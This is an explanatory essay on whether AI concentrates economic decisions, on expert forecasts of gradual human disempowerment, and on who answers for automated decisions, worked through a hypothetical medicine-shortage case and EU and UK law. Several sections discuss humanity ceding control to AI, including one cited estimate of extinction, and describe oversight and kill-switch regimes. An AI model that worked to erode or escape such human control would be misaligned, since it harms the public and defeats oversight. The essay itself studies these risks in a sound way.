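For most of the past century, economists had a strong reason to doubt that anyone could run an economy from the centre. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A warehouse manager knows that a lorry has broken down, and a shopkeeper knows that the school next door is about to close. Much of this knowledge never appears in statistics, and it would be out of date by the time a central planner collected it.

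Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know what happened. The people with the local knowledge make the decisions, and they learn from the price what they need to know about everyone else.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reconsider this argument and suggest that AI weakens both obstacles to central control. They argue that it can turn knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads into data that a company can own and move, and that it can process far more of that data than any planning office could. If so, it may become efficient for fewer, larger organisations to make more of the decisions.

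Alibaba fits this account well, because its software learned from records what human buyers used to know about suppliers' habits. But some local knowledge has been hard to collect, such as what the car-parts merchants heard from manufacturers about new products. An AI agent might get this knowledge by talking to manufacturers itself, if they are willing to tell it the truth. But people have a reason to distort their information when they know a planner will use it, and more computing power doesn't remove that reason.

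Alibaba's success is also weak evidence that anyone could plan a whole economy. Its software works inside a market, so it has data on what customers buy at a given price and what suppliers charge. Hayek's planner would not have had those prices. As a few large planners make more of the decisions, fewer independent buyers and sellers remain to generate prices.

AI could also distort prices by shopping for people. Hadfield and Koh explain that an AI buyer will sometimes misjudge what its owner wants. As with the lenders' models, independent mistakes largely cancel out but shared ones add up. If AI buyers are all biased towards one marketplace, prices may reflect that bias instead of what people want, and mislead a planner that relies on them.

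Automated planning clearly concentrates decisions within companies, as Alibaba's single network for all its products shows. The evidence is thinner for the economy as a whole. Firms often buy their AI from a few suppliers, which points towards concentration, but cheap planning software could also help a small shop compete with a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe a pressure towards centralisation, but nobody has yet measured whether it outweighs the pressures against it.

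### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to estimate the danger from 24 risks between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. One of the risks was loss of human agency, which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce people's control over their lives.

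The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They considered one future in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and another in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Even with precautions, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from loss of human agency at between 5% and 10%. For power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and resources in a few hands, the estimate was 18% without precautions and 11% with them.

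These numbers are high for a five-year period, but there are good reasons to discount them. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The financial threshold is also far lower than the others, because losing $100 billion, a small fraction of the world economy, would be much less severe than a million deaths or the end of democracy.

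The survey is also poorly suited to measuring gradual disempowerment. None of its ten categories of harm is the loss of influence itself, so it might barely capture a population's slow loss of influence if people stayed rich and healthy. Five years is short for a process that could take decades. The survey doesn't independently confirm the theory either, because Saeri and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* to help explain why the experts thought some risks would persist.

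Individual estimates can be far more extreme. Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that leads to its extinction, most likely beginning in the 2030s. This judgement concerns a longer period and a much worse outcome, so the two estimates can't be compared directly.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to an AI far more capable than themselves. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give superintelligent AI decision-making power, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of keeping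 humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

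None of the three executives publicly defended giving up human control, so their stated positions are closer than the headlines made them seem. They also compete for customers and staff, so each has a reason to look more responsible than the others. The distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for a single car but is harder to apply to a system that makes a million decisions a week. Each kettle order is a task, but the software that places all of them helps determine which suppliers survive and which towns keep their factories. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could hand over a great deal of power by delegating tasks alone, without anyone proposing that AI should govern.

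Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered a less dramatic view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of its effects will depend on changes in people and organisations. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

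Companies' behaviour gives them some support. Hardly any British financial firms let agents act with limited human involvement, although the technology would allow more to do so. But organisations can move fast when results are easy to measure. Alibaba went from its first trial to full coverage in about 15 months.

The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain at a slower pace, because a company that takes ten years to replace its staff still ends up without them. But people would have more chances to respond. In a country that votes every five years, a change that takes 40 years leaves time for eight elections, compared with two if it takes ten.

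## Who answers for an automated decision

Even if companies hand over decisions slowly, some automated decisions will hurt people, and those people will want somebody to answer for the harm. Suppose a wholesaler supplies pharmacies in several regions with an epilepsy medicine. Its northern depot sells 6,000 packs a week and holds three weeks' stock, or 18,000 packs. One night, the company that provides the wholesaler's sales data starts reporting northern sales in cartons of ten, and the ordering software reads 600 cartons as 600 packs. It cuts the depot's target from 18,000 packs to 1,800 and proposes selling the other 16,200 to a wholesaler abroad. An operator approves the sale after 20 seconds. The remaining packs last two days and new stock takes ten days to arrive, so the region goes without the medicine for about eight days, and several patients have seizures.

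| Who might answer | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One line on a screen, "surplus stock: 16,200 packs" | Phone the depot and refuse the sale |
| Operations manager | Each operator clears 300 proposals in 100 minutes every morning | Hire more staff, or ban automatic sales of essential medicines |
| Board | The software had reduced the cost of holding stock | Insist on a minimum stock of essential medicines |
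| Software supplier | Its program accepts sales figures without checking the unit | Block sales when demand seems to fall by 90% overnight |
| Data supplier | It had changed the unit and mentioned this in a technical notice | Test the new file with its customers first |

The data supplier knew that the unit had changed, but not how the software would respond. The software supplier could have prevented the sale most easily, but did not know about the change. Only the operator saw the sale before it went through, and she had the least time and information to judge it.

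### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for faults and the operator for misuse. But a machine that goes on learning in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, and blaming either would be unjust. Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

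The medicine case doesn't fit this argument well, because the software followed its formula and any of five parties could have foreseen part of the problem. It is closer to what the political scientist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems responsible for it.

Matthias's argument would apply better if the software were a trained network that had learned from past product withdrawals to sell off stock whenever sales collapse. Nobody would have written that rule or known that it existed. But the managers would still have known that they couldn't fully predict the network, which is a good reason to limit what it may sell. Whoever decided to let the software sell nearly all of a depot's stock can answer for that decision, even if nobody deserves blame for this particular sale.

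*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes several things people want when they ask who is responsible. They may want someone to blame, an explanation for the patients, an account to the public authorities, or someone with a duty to prevent the next failure. Compensation provides none of these. A wholesaler could compensate every patient in full and still be unable to explain why the medicine disappeared.

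### Blaming the nearest person

The operator will probably get more blame than her control over the system justifies. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both stressed human error, although the operators and pilots had been working with confusing automated systems.

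The law can also hold only the human operator criminally responsible when an automated system causes harm. In 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime and charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some responsibility because she had been looking at a phone instead of the road. But Uber had given her a job in which attention predictably fades, and federal investigators had also criticised the company for poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers.

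The wholesaler's operator did nothing comparable. She approved a plausible sale at the pace her employer set, and most people miss dangerous requests in this kind of task. Blaming her would be convenient because retraining an operator costs less than redesigning the software, but it would do very little for patients, since the next operator would have the same 20 seconds to decide.

Companies do not always avoid blame when an automated system fails. After Knight Capital lost $460 million through a faulty order router, the SEC penalised the firm and not the technician who had failed to update one of its eight servers.

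### Holding the firm responsible

People can hold the wholesaler responsible without first finding a guilty employee. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can itself bear responsibility if it faces a real choice, can judge the options and controls what it does. The wholesaler meets these conditions. It chose to let software sell medicines, and its staff collectively had most of the relevant information, including the notice about cartons. Nobody put that information together, but the firm decides who reads technical notices and whom those readers have to tell.

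Holding the firm responsible is a good answer to who should pay, but a less satisfying one to who is to blame, because a firm can't feel guilty or go to prison, and its shareholders or customers may end up paying the fine. A firm's responsibility therefore works best when the people who run it have duties too.

Courts and regulators have been unwilling to let firms blame their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. In October 2026, four UK regulators stated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, according to Legal 500. One of the four, the Competition and Markets Authority, adds that buying an agent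 from a supplier does not transfer responsibility for what it does. Nobody can sue or prosecute the software itself, because AI systems have no legal personality, as Mills notes in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026).

The wholesaler can therefore rarely deny that the sale was its own act. Patients still need to show that the sale broke a legal duty, or that a law entitles them to compensation even if it didn't.

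### Which decisions the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, reverse its output and stop it safely.

A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves one of the eight sensitive areas the Act lists, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. The duties for high-risk systems were postponed in July 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk.

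The Act's list doesn't cover the wholesaler's software, because it leaves out the supply of medicines and software that determines what a depot has in stock. It does cover safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and software that decides whether a person is eligible for public healthcare. A simple reorder rule, such as the one that buys kettles whenever stock falls to 380, isn't an AI system under the Act, whose preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

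Data-protection law doesn't help either. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It applies to decisions about an individual, based on that individual's data. The sale of 16,200 packs affected thousands of patients, but the software had no data on any of them.

| Decision | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by data-protection rules on automated decisions? |
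|---|---|---|
| Ordering or selling stock | No | No |
| Setting the temperature of a moulding machine | Usually not, unless the AI is a safety component | No |
| Trading shares | No | No |
| Judging a consumer's creditworthiness | Yes | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved |
| Judging a company's creditworthiness | No | Usually not |
| Assigning warehouse tasks by workers' individual behaviour | Yes | Yes, if the effect on the worker is serious enough |

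So the main planning, risk and production decisions of an automated network mostly fall outside both laws, while a decision about one worker's tasks may fall under both. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to protect individuals from unfair treatment and unsafe products, not from shortages.

Where data-protection law applies, courts can look beyond formal authority. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court asked who had real authority. By the same reasoning, a 20-second approval would be a weak defence if the rule applied to decisions about stock.

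### Would Article 14 have saved the medicine?

Even if lawmakers had added medicine supply to the list, Article 14 might not have prevented the sale. A stop button would have prevented further sales but could not have brought back packs that had already left the country. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this problem for AI agents in general. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, and reversing an action requires a safe state to return to. They also doubt that people can follow agents that act at superhuman speed, particularly when several interact.

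Another weakness they find is that the Act doesn't clearly require the customer to adopt every oversight measure the supplier recommends. The supplier has to build in oversight measures or recommend some to the customer. The customer has to appoint competent people, follow the instructions for use and suspend the system if it notices a serious risk. The software supplier could therefore recommend a second signature for large sales, and the wholesaler might lawfully do without it.

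This criticism applies most strongly to general-purpose agents, whose mistakes are hard to list beforehand. An ordering program can do far fewer things. Anyone who considered how it might harm patients would soon realize it could empty a depot, and could program it to stop before that happened.

### Rules for automated traders

Financial law deals with speed more practically. EU rules require firms to test their trading algorithms and to have pre-trade checks, a kill switch and live monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. The firms must also review their controls every year. In the US, the SEC's market access rule makes brokers responsible for similar checks, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply.

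These rules require the firm to decide in advance what its software must never do, but they do not require a person to approve each trade. If the medicine had been a share, selling 90% of a position because one figure changed might well have hit a limit or set off an alert. The wholesaler's software had a spending limit on purchases but no limit on sales, and no law on automated decisions required a limit on sales.

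A legal duty alone is not enough, however. The US rule was already in force when Knight Capital left its $2 million limit unconnected.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic, and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank is considering safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse.

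### Duties that already exist

The most useful law in the medicine case long predates AI agents. EU medicines law requires manufacturers and distributors to ensure, within the limits of their responsibilities, that pharmacies have appropriate and continued supplies. Countries can also require wholesalers to keep an adequate range of medicines for a particular area. Under EU distribution guidelines, wholesalers should check that a computer system works reliably before they use it. Each wholesaler must also name a responsible person, whose job includes ensuring that any such supply obligations are met.

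These duties apply whether a person, a formula or a neural network sold the packs, because they concern the result. National rules differ, and a regulator's penalty doesn't automatically compensate a patient. But the authorities would have a named person to question, unlike in a shortage of ordinary goods such as kettles.

UK company law gives directors a more general duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. After a single trader brought down Barings Bank in 1995, an English court held that directors may delegate tasks but must still understand the business well enough to supervise the people who carry them out. Delegating to software should presumably require at least as much understanding and supervision.

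In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. Shareholders sued, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. The board of a medicine wholesaler is in a similar position if it has never asked how the company's software could cause a shortage.

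However, directors owe these duties to the company. If the board neglects them, the company or its shareholders can sue over the money they lost, but the patients generally can't. Delaware's standard is also hard to breach, because a board that set up a reasonable system will usually avoid liability even if the system failed.

### What the new Product Liability Directive leaves out

Injured patients may have a better claim against the software supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the supplier to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult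 and the claim is likely to be right.

A patient whose seizure caused a head injury could claim for the injury and for lost earnings. But a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and no court has yet decided what safety a patient may expect from a stock-ordering program. The supplier will say its program calculated correctly from wrong data. The patient can reply that a program for medicines should flag a 90% fall in sales overnight.

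The data supplier might be liable too. Information by itself isn't a product under the Directive, but a digital service that a product needs in order to work can count as a component. The preamble's example is live traffic data for a navigation system. The data supplier's liability would depend partly on whether the software supplier chose or approved the data service, or the wholesaler connected it on its own.

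The Directive excludes most of the other losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A pharmacy can't recover its lost sales, and the wholesaler can't recover the cost of emergency deliveries, because these losses are purely financial. The same rule would exclude unsold kettles, Knight Capital's trading losses and the savings of crypto borrowers. Anyone with such losses has to rely on their contracts or prove that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

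### Named managers in British finance

UK financial regulation holds individuals accountable as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and the manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas it covers. Mills expects this personal accountability to discourage firms from treating fines as a cost of doing business.

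Under the regime, regulators can penalize managers who rely too much on a supplier. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready for the move without checking this thoroughly enough.

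Mills asked where this accountability would come under strain as the human role changes:

| Role of the human | Finding on the Senior Managers Regime | The medicine case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, collaborator or consultant | Works effectively, although people may need to challenge the AI's advice | A planner decides whether to sell the surplus |
| Approver | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes more difficult | The operator approves 300 proposals in 100 minutes |
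| Observer | A "pressure point", because meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate | The software sells the packs and someone reads about it later |

The same manager is named on the statement as a firm moves down this table, but it becomes uncertain which steps are reasonable for a manager who can neither follow the decisions nor fully explain the model. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify this and monitor how far firms move, and suggests that more transparent models and better testing tools could reduce some of the difficulty. No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the basic model of accountability. The review covers retail finance, and Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* warns firms in wholesale markets not to assume that the findings apply to them.

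The FCA has since explained its expectations in two publications without writing new rules. The first, in October 2026, contained 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge a decision, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also wants human oversight to be more than a formality.

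The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and how to control them in real time and under stress, whether they built or bought them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists fines, bans on individuals and prosecution among the possible sanctions.

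Many firms may struggle to meet this standard because their approach is close to Abarca's. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems, as Legal 500 reports.

Firms also have to decide whom to name as responsible for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the regulators see no need for a separate senior manager for AI, and expects responsibility in many firms to fall on the head of operations, who usually runs the technology. That person may understand the technology well but know very little about the lending decisions. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to name both the person who oversees each model day to day and the person ultimately accountable.

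### What the largest companies disclose

Outside finance, the public often can't tell whether a company has thought about such risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, checking whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about 8 percentage points.

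Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Existing laws address these risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users don't want.

The study measures only what companies disclose. A wholesaler might manage its ordering software well and never mention it in an annual report, and a careless competitor might copy a paragraph about AI risk from another company. Still, the results mean investors, customers and regulators can't rely on voluntary statements. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report which AI risks they face and what they do about each. They point out that when the UK made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative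 to European peers. A similar rule for AI might achieve less, because the risk of a shortage that has never happened is much harder to measure than emissions.

### What would have kept the medicine in the region?

Lawmakers could respond to a case like this in several ways:

| Measure | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Gives the liable company a reason to pay for better checks | Patients needn't prove carelessness |
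| Insurance | The insurer may demand a minimum stock | Money is available even if the wholesaler is small |
| Decision logs | Earlier near misses may reveal the weakness | Investigators can see what each party knew |
| Named manager | One person has to ask how the software could cause a shortage | Authorities and patients know whom to question |

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. If patients must prove fault, many claims will fail, and the wholesaler may skip a worthwhile check for the same reason the retailer dropped its reviewers. Strict liability would make the wholesaler pay for more of the harm.

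Patients would still have to prove that the shortage caused their injuries. Suppose ten patients in the region would normally have had a serious seizure in those eight days, and 18 did. The shortage probably caused eight of the 18, so without further evidence the chance that it caused any particular one is 44%. A court that requires more than 50% could reject all 18 claims, and the wholesaler would pay nothing, even under strict liability. Courts could instead award each patient 44% of the loss, so that the wholesaler paid for eight seizures in total, but they have done this only in a few special kinds of case.

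Insurance would make compensation more certain, but as with the retailer's reviews, it would encourage better checks only if the premium depended on them. The policy also has to cover what caused the loss. The FCA suggests that financial firms consider cyber insurance, according to Mondaq, but a policy written for hacking may not pay out when a supplier changes a unit in good faith.

A decision log would help most if somebody read it before anything went wrong. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses. A similar rule for medicines might have alerted the wholesaler to an earlier mix-up of units at another firm. After the sale, a log could protect the operator or condemn her. If it records only "approved by operator, 08:14", it will help to shift blame onto her for a failure she had little control over. It should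 also record what the screen displayed, how long she had and how many other proposals were waiting.

A named manager could have made the largest difference, because the manager's duty starts before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on a patient winning in court. EU medicines law already provides for one. But the manager needs the power and the budget to change the software, and would otherwise just take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. The manager would also have to write a limit that didn't depend on the software's data. A minimum stock of "two weeks' sales" would have changed nothing, because the software, using the same wrong data, would have set it at 1,200 packs, fewer than the 1,800 it kept anyway. A minimum of 12,000 packs would have kept the region supplied until the new stock arrived.
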